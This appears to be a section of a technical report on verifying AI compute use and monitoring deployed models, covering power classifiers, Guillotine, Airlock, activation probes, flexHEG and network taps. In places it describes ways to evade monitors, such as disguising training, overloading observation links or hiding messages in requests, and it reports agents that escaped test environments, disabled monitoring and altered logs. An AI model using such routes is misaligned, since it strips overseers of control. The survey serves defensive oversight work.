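Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by measuring the current in a GPU's power cable with a probe that a verifier could own. On one H200, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of four unfamiliar disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle other new disguises.

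Disguise slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the same model, so a 30-day run would take between about 42 and 98 days.

These classifiers seem good enough to tell an inspector where to look, but less suitable for calculating a legal total. If one missed 4.8 per cent of the training in the 10,000-chip example, the recorded total would be 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Classifiers can also raise false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training, so in a cluster of 10,000 chips that only served users, it might flag around 300 at any moment. Taking more readings would be of limited help, since the classifier would probably misjudge the same job in the same way each time.

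Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and then learns from their scores. Writing the answers looks like inference on the chip, even though its purpose is to train the model. A classifier that sorts workloads by chip activity would leave most of that computation out of the training total.

### Looking for chips that do not report

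If 2,000 of the 10,000 chips in a training run have no meter, the metered chips still exchange results with them. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. They intend it mainly to limit cluster size, but if the chips also logged the identities they met, a verifier could look for chips that had taken part in the run without submitting a log.

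O'Gara and colleagues identify several ways around such checks. Chips could pass data through their host processors instead of the direct links, though this would slow training. A few compromised chips could connect two groups that looked separate. Newer training methods also need less communication between distant sites, which makes the boundary of a cluster harder to establish.

Monfared and colleagues propose a test for a GPU whose counters, firmware and host are all untrusted. The verifier sends the GPU a task based on a fresh random number and times the answer, because a GPU that is busy with another job tends to answer late. One task is to multiply large matrices. Another is to find an input whose hash falls below a target value. If each guess has probability *p* of success, the GPU needs 1/*p* guesses on average, so the verifier can set the amount of work by choosing the target. A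 third task is a series of steps that the GPU has to do in order, and a fourth tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

This could help check an operator's claim that some of its accelerators are idle. The verifier could give those chips enough tasks to keep them fully busy, so that a hidden training job on them would delay the answers. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as rough indicators of use, not as proof. The hash-guessing task also uses a lot of power. An operator might pass the tasks to other chips, although the paper argues that the matrix task is hard to offload to smaller GPUs or a remote cloud without a noticeable delay.

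Both methods start from chips the verifier already knows about. If the 2,000 unlogged chips were training a separate model in another building, they would not need to exchange data with the metered ones, and the verifier could not send them a task. The verifier would have to find them through evidence from outside the chips, such as sales records or the building's electricity use.

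## Safety monitors that watch a running model

A safety monitor needs more access than a meter that only counts operations, because it has to read the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity. The model must not be able to access the monitor in return. Most partitions are poorly suited to this because they block traffic in both directions.

The model itself counts as an adversary because AI agents (models that run programs and use other tools on someone's behalf) have escaped their test environments. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent cases, including some in which agents disabled monitoring or altered logs.

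A hostile model's ability to interfere with a monitor depends on where the model can run code. The operator's serving software chooses the GPU routines that compute a language model. It launches much the same routines for every request, and the model affects only the numbers that pass through them. An agent has more power because it can also run commands, usually on a CPU. A monitor that runs alongside the agent's tools is therefore more exposed than one that runs only on the GPU, unless the agent's task includes writing GPU code.

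### One-way access

A safety monitor needs one-way access, meaning it can read the workload but the workload cannot read or change it. The table compares four arrangements on today's hardware, ignoring side channels.

| Arrangement | Can the monitor read the workload? | Can the workload read the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate GPU instances | No | No |
| Separate confidential VMs | Only memory that they share | Only memory that they share |
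| Both in one program | Yes | Yes, if it can run its own code there |
| Monitor in the hypervisor | Yes, unless the workload is in a confidential VM | No |

According to Nvidia's *Deployment Considerations*, a guide to MIG, two instances on the same GPU have been able to exchange data directly since driver version R570, although older documentation ruled this out. But Nvidia still does not support CUDA IPC between GPU instances. CUDA IPC is the usual way for one program to open another's GPU memory, so a monitor in its own instance cannot use it to inspect the model. The workload, meanwhile, could use the leaks that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found to tell when the monitor is busy.

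CUDA IPC works between compute instances, which are subdivisions of one GPU instance. Compute instances have separate arithmetic units but share memory, so a monitor using this method would lose the private route to memory that makes MIG a strong partition. The workload's software would also have to give the monitor access to its memory, and it could expose the wrong part.

Under ordinary virtualisation, a hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory and can give a monitor in a second virtual machine read-only access to it. However, the hypervisor usually runs on the same cores as the workload and may leave traces of its own secrets there. Core gapping avoids this problem, but it is designed for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read.

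A monitor with one-way access to a model can still be compromised by the data it reads. The model determines its own output, and output that triggers a bug in the monitor could give the model control of the monitor. The part of the monitor that first handles the data should therefore be small and simple.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building one-way access into the processor. The adversary is a deployed model that studies its surroundings to escape. The paper does not cover training runs.

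The processor has two kinds of core. Once the machine has started, model cores run only the model's software, and hypervisor cores run only the monitoring software. Each group has its own caches and main memory, so the model cannot evict anything from the hypervisor's caches. No wire connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so a mistake in the page tables cannot expose that memory.

Control buses run from the hypervisor cores to the model cores, and the model cannot use them. Through these buses, a hypervisor core can:

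- pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power;
- read and change the registers of a paused core;
- set watchpoints on chosen pieces of the model's code or memory;
- erase leftover data in a core's internal parts, where the model might hide information from one moment to the next;
- stop the model from adding new executable code to its memory.

Another private bus lets a hypervisor core read and write the main memory of paused model cores. Hypervisor cores can control model cores, but not the reverse. If an operator let a regulator's software run on the hypervisor cores, the regulator could use this memory access to copy or alter the model.

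A model core cannot contact a network card, disk or GPU directly. It has to use a port, which is a channel to one particular device:

1. The model core writes its request in a small region of memory that both kinds of core can reach, and interrupts a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and can log it. If the request is acceptable, it operates the device itself.
3. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

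The hardware limits how often a model core can interrupt, so the model cannot overwhelm the monitor with requests. The model can still time the replies, which might reveal how busy the hypervisor core is.

Before an administrator loads a model, a control terminal uses attestation to check that the machine has genuine Guillotine hardware and the right hypervisor. Inspectors also visit periodically to look for tampering and added hardware. The terminal and the hypervisor cores keep exchanging signals. If either stops receiving the other's signals, the machine powers down and disconnects its cables, so a model that stopped its monitor from signaling would also shut itself down.

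Seven administrators control how tightly the machine confines the model. Any three can tighten the restrictions, and relaxing them takes five. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers in case a model manipulates some of the administrators, but the rule could also be useful to a verifier such as a regulator. With three of the seven votes, a regulator could tighten the restrictions alone, and the operator's four votes would not be enough to relax them.

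Today's chips already offer some of this.

| Part of Guillotine | Availability |
|---|---|
| Cores reserved for the hypervisor | Possible now with software settings or modified firmware |
| All input and output through logged ports | Possible now, but slower than direct access to devices |
| Attestation before loading | Available on servers with TEEs, though not for Guillotine's own features |
| Lock against new executable code | Apple uses a similar lock; the circuitry is cheap |
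| Separate caches and memory for the two kinds of core | Needs new silicon |
| Private buses to control model cores and read their memory | Needs new silicon |

Many chips have debugging connections that can pause a core and read its registers, so the control buses would be partly familiar to chipmakers. But Mickens and colleagues have not built their design, and they give no figures for its speed or cost. A hypervisor core has to pause a model core before reading its memory, so frequent inspection could slow the model considerably.

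The lock against new code also does not block interpreted programs. Many agents write programs in languages such as Python, which an interpreter already in memory can run. The processor treats such a program as data, so the model can create and run it without adding executable code.

A bigger problem is that Guillotine runs its monitoring on CPU cores and treats the GPU as a device behind a port, although the GPU does most of a large model's arithmetic. The hypervisor core can observe every command and all data sent to the GPU. Mickens and colleagues write that it can also follow each step of a model's forward pass, but the private bus they describe connects only to the model cores' memory. To inspect a model on a GPU, the hypervisor core would have to copy the data out through the port. It would also have to check the programs that the model's software sends to the GPU, because the lock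 covers only the model cores.

Mickens and colleagues leave the judging to a "black-box misbehavior detector", which they assume rather than design. It receives Guillotine's observations and returns a verdict. They describe several kinds of detector that would fit, such as filters on prompts and answers, but how well the monitor could detect danger would depend entirely on the one an operator installed.

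### Watching an agent's actions

An agent can do little harm without sending a message, opening a file or calling another program. If all of these actions go through a monitor, it can check them without access to the model's internals.

Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype of this kind, Airlock, that is much closer to existing hardware than Guillotine. It uses Arm's CCA to run the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs. The agent's VM has only two outside connections, one for network traffic and one for files, and the supervisor's VM handles both. The supervisor checks each request against a policy, logs it, and supplies passwords or access keys only for requests it approves. Even an agent that takes over its VM's operating system cannot change the policy or the log, as long as the supervisor, the hardware and the firmware remain sound.

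The two VMs exchange data through memory that the host cannot read. Abdollahi and colleagues also changed Arm's trusted firmware so that one VM can alert the other without going through the host, which cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds. Network throughput between the VMs was 51 to 70 per cent lower than between two programs in the same VM, but the researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks. They took the measurements on a small development board that only approximates a chip with Arm's security features. A version for AMD or Intel servers would need those companies' help.

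Airlock does not guarantee that the supervisor keeps running, but stopping it also cuts the agent's network and file connections. This is an advantage over a usage log, which an operator can switch off while the workload keeps running. A hostile host could still collude with the agent, for example by reading messages the agent hides in its requests to the virtual hardware that the host manages.

A regulator would also want evidence that the checks took place. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU AI Act requires, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. For each task, KNOX lists the rules that apply, the tools the agent should use and their order. A monitor compares every action with this list and blocks any that do not match. The system records each action and verdict in a chain of hashes and signs the record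 through attestation, so that several regulators can check it independently without access to the model's weights.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on an Intel server with an H100, and attestation added less than 1 per cent to the running time. Their threat model is milder than Airlock's. The attacker can plant malicious instructions in a web page or other outside material that the agent reads, but the models come from trusted sources. KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law, but a valid signature does not show that the judgement was right.

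Both systems can miss harm in actions that the rules allow. For instance, if an agent has permission to send email, the monitor has to work out from the message whether it contains a stolen secret, which the agent may have disguised. A monitor that could look inside the model might notice the theft, but it would have to read far more data.

### How much data a model produces inside

For each token, every layer of a language model calculates a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers train small classifiers called probes to recognise signs of misuse or deception in these vectors. A probe adds little computation because the model already calculates the vectors. The main overhead comes from moving them to a monitor somewhere else.

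Suppose each vector has 8,192 values of two bytes each, or about 16 KB. If the model processes 10,000 tokens per second for all its users together, one layer produces about 0.16 GB of vectors per second. A model with 80 layers produces

$$8{,}192 \times 2 \times 80 \times 10{,}000 \approx 13 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes per second}$$

or about 13 GB/s. The PCIe link between an H100 and its host carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so the monitor would use a fifth of that capacity for outgoing data. Storing everything would take about 1.1 million GB per day. One layer would still fill about 14,000 GB.

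A model of this shape has around 70 billion weights, too many for one 80 GB accelerator. If the operator split the layers evenly between two, each would send about 6.6 GB/s over its own link. That seems manageable, but it covers only one vector per layer, a small part of what happens inside a model. Seven vectors of the same size per layer would come to 92 GB/s in total, or 46 GB/s on each link. The rate also rises sharply when the model reads a long prompt, because it can process many tokens at once.

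Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured how much copying values out of a running model slows it on an H100. Their software copies chosen values into a reserved area of GPU memory and sends them to the host while the model keeps running. With seven observation points per layer, it slowed three models of 4 to 14 billion weights by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent. A standard method that makes the model wait for each transfer slowed them by 34 to 60 per cent.

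The slowdown grew steeply once the data exceeded the link's capacity. In a test where the model only processed prompts, Yu and colleagues copied everything from 325 observation points, including the attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. The job took roughly seven to eight times as long. A bigger buffer delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it.

When the link is full, the software can either make the model wait or leave some requests unobserved. In one overload test, leaving requests unobserved reduced the slowdown from 692 to 56 per cent. This may be fine for research, but it leaves a safety monitor open to attack. An adversary could send many long prompts at once and hope that the monitor misses the harmful one. Making the model wait avoids this, but it lets anyone who can overload the link slow the service for everyone else.

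Partitioning does not remove this overhead, because reserving cores, cache ways or a GPU slice for the monitor does not make the link any faster. Putting the monitor on a separate GPU instance would probably add to the overhead, because CUDA IPC would be unavailable and the data might have to go through the host's memory.

### Putting the probe next to the model

Running the probes on the accelerator and sending out only their results avoids most of the traffic. One thousand yes-or-no results take up 125 bytes, compared with about 1.3 million bytes for the 80 vectors for one token.

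In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 probes at once inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and kept 97 to 98 per cent of vLLM's normal throughput. Each probe is a short logical rule about recognisable features of the model's activations, for example that one of two features is present and a third is absent. The rules used about four features on average. A regulator and an operator could read such a rule and agree on it, which would be much harder with an ordinary probe made of thousands of weights.

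The probes' weak point is accuracy. Across 24 tasks on a model with 9 billion weights, their short rules were right 80 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than a much larger classifier that used 16,000 features (82 per cent). But a monitor that is wrong about one time in five is too unreliable to halt jobs by itself. It might be useful for choosing which conversations a slower, more careful monitor should examine.

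The probes also have almost no isolation, because they run in the same program as the model and share its memory. This may be acceptable for a model that produces only text, which has no direct way to change the serving software. A model that can run its own code in that program could switch the probes off or replace their outputs. The operator could do the same, unless the serving software runs in a confidential VM and attestation shows that it includes the probes.

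A protected partition could prevent changes to the probes' results after they arrive, but this would not solve the problem because the workload's own program would still produce them. Yu and colleagues' software has a similar weakness, since its observation points are part of the model's code. To work against a hostile operator or a workload that controls its own GPU program, the monitor would need hardware that reads the accelerator's memory without relying on that program.

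### Checking that the GPU ran the right program

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams et al., 2025) presents a check that might reveal a missing probe. A GPU job consists of many short routines called kernels. ShadowScope first runs the job in safe conditions and records how the GPU's performance counters, such as those for instructions and memory accesses, change during each kernel. It then compares readings from later runs with these references. Small marker routines before and after each kernel produce a distinctive reading that shows where one kernel ends and the next begins.

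In the test closest to removing a probe, an attacker made the GPU skip or blank out layers of image-recognition networks. ShadowScope detected 95 per cent of the altered runs on average, with false alarms on 2 per cent of normal ones. It was less reliable for very short kernels because the counters gave too few readings; for example, it raised false alarms on 25 per cent of normal runs of a fast sorting program. Other programs on the same GPU also distorted the readings.

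Almusaddar and colleagues assume that the attacker has no administrator rights and cannot tamper with the counters. They also designed a version with a checker on the GPU, which would not need the host's software for its readings and could stop a suspicious kernel. In simulation, this version slowed programs by 4.6 per cent on average and added 0.03 per cent to the chip's area, but the simulated chip was based on a graphics card from 2010. The reference readings would be stored in the GPU's main memory, so an operator who could not forge the counters might replace the reference readings instead.

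This kind of check might help show that the probes ran, but it cannot judge a model's behaviour. Almusaddar and colleagues tested small benchmark programs and image networks, not language models. A language-model server constantly mixes requests of different lengths, so its normal readings would vary more, and a missing probe would probably be harder to spot.

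## Monitors on separate hardware

A check that runs on the accelerator, such as ShadowScope's comparison of counter readings, relies on parts that the chip's owner might be able to alter. A monitor on its own hardware avoids this problem, but it can observe only what leaves the chip or what the chip lets it read. Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Part II*, the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA, that an H100 exchanges data with its own memory at about 3,000 GB per second, with other accelerators over NVLink at 900, and with the rest of the network over PCIe at 128. A monitor on the PCIe connection therefore has access to about 4 per cent as much traffic as one beside the memory.

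### The guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne call their design flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small guarantee processor checks what an accelerator does, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The processor's design would be public, so that the operator and the verifier could both search it for back doors. In the version that trusts the accelerator least, all data and instructions reach it through a component called an interlock:

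1. The operator's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as it sends the work to the accelerator.
2. The interlock passes on the instructions and data, and the guarantee processor reads them on the way.
3. The guarantee processor recalculates a small random part of the results to check that the accelerator did what the operator declared.
4. The interlock encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so that only approved accelerators can read it.
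5. The guarantee processor signs a certificate that the job obeyed the agreed rules, without revealing the model or its data.

For the recalculation, the guarantee processor should ideally be as fast as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors in a Blackwell chip. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power.

An interlock could also stop an operator from hiding a training run by splitting it into several jobs, because it attaches the count of operations to the data instead of the job. Each interlock keeps a list of every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with the number of operations each has done, and sends this list with any data. The receiving interlock merges the list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each accelerator.

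Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With a separate entry for each accelerator, A correctly records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million accelerators would take about 30 MB.

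An operator could try to break this chain by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for incoming data or delaying large imports. If every run had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and its output could not return for three months, ten runs in a row would take more than two years.

An interlock may be quickest to build on the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Some data-centre companies already replace this card with their own, and it can read an accelerator's memory directly. However, the card does not carry the NVLink traffic inside a server, and Nvidia's confidential computing blocks outside devices from reading GPU memory. Missing the NVLink traffic probably matters little for counting large runs, because a run of 10²⁵ operations has to use the network. Eight accelerators like those in the earlier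 10,000-chip example would need about 99 years to do that many operations by themselves.

Like a separate security processor, the guarantee processor would avoid most of the leaks that affect cache and core partitions. But two parties who distrust each other would both have to trust it. They could compare random samples of finished chips with the published design, or buy three processors from different makers and accept any result that two of them agree on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. Combining several methods might work better.

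### The enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also has sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, which run on a battery when the main power is off. If they detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator, for example by discharging capacitors through the chip.

Heat makes an AI chip hard to enclose. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure's walls have to let heat out while keeping probes out. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing air through metal foam, or cooling the chip with a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. Repairs are also a problem, because someone could tamper with the hardware each time the enclosure is legitimately opened. A large enclosure could stay shut if it contained spare accelerators, but an attacker who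 opened it would reach many chips at once.

Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic processors. In April 2025, four such products had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

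### Thousands of small security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, keeps the protection on the accelerator's own silicon but divides it among thousands of tiny security blocks. Each block controls a simple but necessary function, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its function does not work.
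2. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to an authorising body.
3. The authorising body signs the number. The signed number is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops again.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The blocks need only a public key to check a signature, so they contain no secret that an owner with a chip laboratory could extract. This is an advantage over attestation. To run the chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

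Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100. Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors per block is too tight once designers add defences against side channels and voltage glitches. The concern about side channels seems weak here, since this design has no secret to leak. Even if the defences tripled the size of each block, together they would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip.

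These blocks ration computation instead of recording it. The authorising body would know how many operations it had licensed, and therefore the most the chip could have performed, but nothing about the job. Each renewal for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would also require 100 million licences, one for every block.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that operators could fit between accelerators in existing hardware. The traffic would include intermediate results and possibly the programs. But the paper lists as an open problem how to confirm from this traffic that a cluster ran only the job its operator declared.

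Cankaya and colleagues put their device at the edge of the data centre instead. They build on an idea called "digital perimeters" from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin School's report on possible AI treaties. The device handles traffic in both directions:

1. A gateway decrypts incoming data and passes it through the device.
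2. The device replaces the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and evens out the packets' timing. The operator and verifier generate the replacement values together, so neither can choose them.
3. The device calculates a hash of the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
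5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a closed facility, which reruns the computation and compares the results.

If one record in 1,000 is false, a random check of 3,200 records has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks does not grow with the data centre's traffic, but the operator must store all the data for as long as the agreement requires.

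This arrangement largely avoids the trust problem of the guarantee processor. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on a similar system, argues that both sides need to trust only simple analogue parts, which they can inspect. Each side can use its own processors for everything else and check the other's output.

A tap at the edge makes the results of secret training hard to send out over the network, but it does not detect the training directly. Someone could still carry the results out of the building, since the 115-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up only 230 GB at two bytes per weight, which fits on a memory card. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the building is physically monitored, and leave undeclared data centres outside their scope. The delayed checks also make the device unsuitable as a safety monitor, because its hashes would help investigators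 only afterwards, whereas an interlock could halt a job as soon as it detected a problem.

### Meters, registries and inspectors

Data centres already have electricity meters, and secret computation has to use power. Two thousand B200s can draw 2.4 megawatts before cooling, so an operator that left that many out of its records would have trouble hiding their power use from a meter at the site boundary. However, the meter cannot distinguish a training run from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published error rates for detecting AI training from power use, and says regulators need them before they can base decisions on this method.

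Power readings are more useful when a verifier can compare them with declared jobs or sample workloads. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, sensors give an estimate of all the computing a data centre did, and the operator's declared jobs must add up to that total. Secure computers rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that they are real. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests in its *Summary* (2026) giving verifiers temporary access to sample workloads, so they can learn what harmless use looks like in a particular data centre.

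A registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. This seems manageable because, by Ansari's count, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres as of 2023. A registry cannot prevent smuggling by itself, and chips, unlike nuclear material, do not emit radiation that border guards can detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs in about seven months.

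Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with the registry and look for signs of tampering. These visits don't need new technology, but they take a lot of work, cannot provide continuous coverage and help only at sites the verifier knows about.

### How the designs compare

Few of these designs have faced a real attack, so the last column is an estimate based on how each one works.

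| Design | Shared with the workload | What it observes | Readiness | Main cost | Adversaries it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG partition | Chip, firmware, power supply | Its own slice, plus data that software copies to it | On sale | At least a seventh of the accelerator | The workload's code |
| Guarantee processor | Enclosure and power supply | Traffic through the interlock, perhaps memory | Needs research | $10–100 million to develop | Workload and administrator; an owner, if the enclosure holds |
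| Security blocks | The accelerator's silicon | Only how much allowance is left | Needs research | About 0.5% of the chip | Workload, administrator and most owners; perhaps a state |
| Tap at the data centre's edge | Network links | Data entering and leaving | Published design | A few months' work by a small team for a demonstration device | All four, if inspectors also watch the building |
| Power sensors | Power cables | Electricity use | Test equipment | Sensors and a trusted cluster for analysis | Administrator; an owner, if sensors are sealed |
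| Registry and inspection | Nothing | Where chips are and whether someone has opened them | Inspection possible now | Inspectors' time | All four at known sites, if tampering leaves evidence |

A workload can still disguise its power use, as the classifier tests showed, even when nobody can alter the sensor.

Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are in the top category, and chip registries are near-term. Most of the mechanisms that would be most useful for a treaty are among the least mature, including on-chip metering, flexHEG and the security blocks, which all need more research. Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured flexHEG or the security blocks, or tested them against physical attacks.

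The verification literature broadly agrees. One important difference is that Ansari's list omits network taps, which Baker and colleagues count as one of six layers of verification. Their other layers are security features on the chip, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could provide some evidence without the others, so a flaw in one would not ruin the scheme. Baker and colleagues expect that the hardware-based layers could still be circumvented until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

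A second set of ratings, made for treaties, shows how much the setting matters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a medium rating to classifying a server's work from the traffic between its chips, and estimates that this would take less than a year to develop. It gives a low rating to recognising large training runs by the number of accelerators they use. Under a treaty, the state is effectively the only customer, and it can split a large job into smaller ones that look innocent. An interlock's flexible accounting could help, because it follows the data from one job to the next.

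Working hardware exists mainly for power measurement. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power readings, but this is far short of an interlock in a sealed enclosure. Gargiulo and Kulp's electric current probe worked on one H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports further measurements on an H200 with sensors from Amodo Design, a company that provides instrumented GPUs for security research. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building verification tools but needs governments and AI companies to say which claims they most want to check.

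### Tamper evidence and time

Tamper-evident hardware only has to make a large attack likely to leave traces, even if it cannot keep out a state with a chip laboratory. Ansari argues that this is enough for a treaty, because a laboratory can spend weeks opening and rewiring one chip but cannot plausibly do so for thousands. As with random attestation checks, inspectors need only a small sample. Checking 60 servers gives them a 95 per cent chance of finding a broken seal if the operator has broken one in 20.

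This assumes that inspectors can choose the servers and recognise a broken seal. Some Cold War seals turned out to be defeatable. A hidden flaw from design or manufacturing is a bigger worry, since it could affect every chip without anyone opening a server. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states.

Petrie and Aarne argue that the choice between tamper evidence and tamper response depends on what the verifier wants. Tamper evidence is enough to find out what an operator did, provided the operator cares about being caught. Enforcing a promise about future use requires a tamper response, because evidence of tampering won't deter an operator who has decided to break the agreement openly. However, a faulty sensor could trigger the response and destroy an expensive accelerator whose owner had done nothing wrong.

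The new silicon needed for on-chip metering would also take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, according to the estimate Ansari relies on. If chipmakers began in January 2027, enough accelerators would have the new circuits between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for flexHEG built into accelerators. They hoped to have devices ready for large data centres by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

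Governments can impose such a design only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari's chart shows this period ending around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are rough, but they leave little time for delay. Devices that can be added to existing accelerators could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a retrofitted flexHEG would take two to four years if integration goes smoothly, and taps and power sensors should be even simpler.

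### Which design suits which user

A cooperative developer keeping its own records needs none of the new hardware. It can log jobs from a reserved core and run a safety monitor in a separate virtual machine that controls the agent's connections. Sealed enclosures would add little, since they would mostly guard against tampering by the developer itself. The developer might still want an outside power reading as an inexpensive check on whether its logs are complete.

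A domestic regulator can demand documents, fine companies and protect whistleblowers, which reduces its need for perfect hardware. Petrie and Aarne think software in a TEE may be secure enough for such a regulator, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Ansari would supplement adapted GPU counters with cloud records and checks on customers' identities. The cheap memory-bus attacks of 2025 weaken the case for relying on a TEE alone, so the regulator should also use power readings and occasional inspections.

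Export control mainly requires knowing where chips are and who has them, so a registry and location checks fit it better than a compute meter. In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check fails if an owner can copy the chip's signing key and answer from somewhere else. Security blocks could make a smuggled chip useless without new licences, but they would also give the authorising body power over chips that were not smuggled.

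Rivals in a treaty need the most evidence but can share the least information. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show each side that the other was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. For the near future, the best combination seems to be taps, sealed power sensors, registries and inspections, with guarantee processors added later. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum version, in which the operator declares its workloads and the verifier checks them with devices outside the chips and a separate computing cluster that can send out very little data.

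### Political and security objections

Nvidia opposes putting back doors and kill switches in its chips. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a company blog post in August 2025 that they would help hackers and hostile governments. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

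The objection applies most directly to security blocks and tamper-responsive enclosures, which are designed to switch chips off. Petrie acknowledges that someone who stole the authorising keys could license any chip, and that destroying every copy of the keys could permanently disable every chip. He proposes requiring several independent parties to sign each licence and keeping backups of the keys in different places. This reduces the danger, but the keys would still be a very attractive target. A passive tap or power sensor has no such keys and cannot stop the accelerator, so breaking into one would do much less damage.

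Nvidia's own location software, Fleet Intelligence, complicates the company's position. Reber distinguished hardware kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence is meant to report on chips, not disable them, but it is no longer optional for the foreign cloud providers that have to run it. Nvidia evidently accepts some outside monitoring of chips after sale, at least when it runs the service itself.

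Chinese officials have reason to distrust any monitor that an American company designs and updates. Publishing the design and letting several governments approve updates together would help. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor accept an update only if a set number of named parties have signed it. This prevents one government from quietly changing the rules, but it lets a few governments block an urgent security fix.

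States could also use a monitoring system against their own citizens or companies. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate work. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, which would exempt nearly all individuals and universities. They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action. These limits work only if the parties keep respecting them, since a government that controls a device able to inspect large training runs might later inspect small ones.
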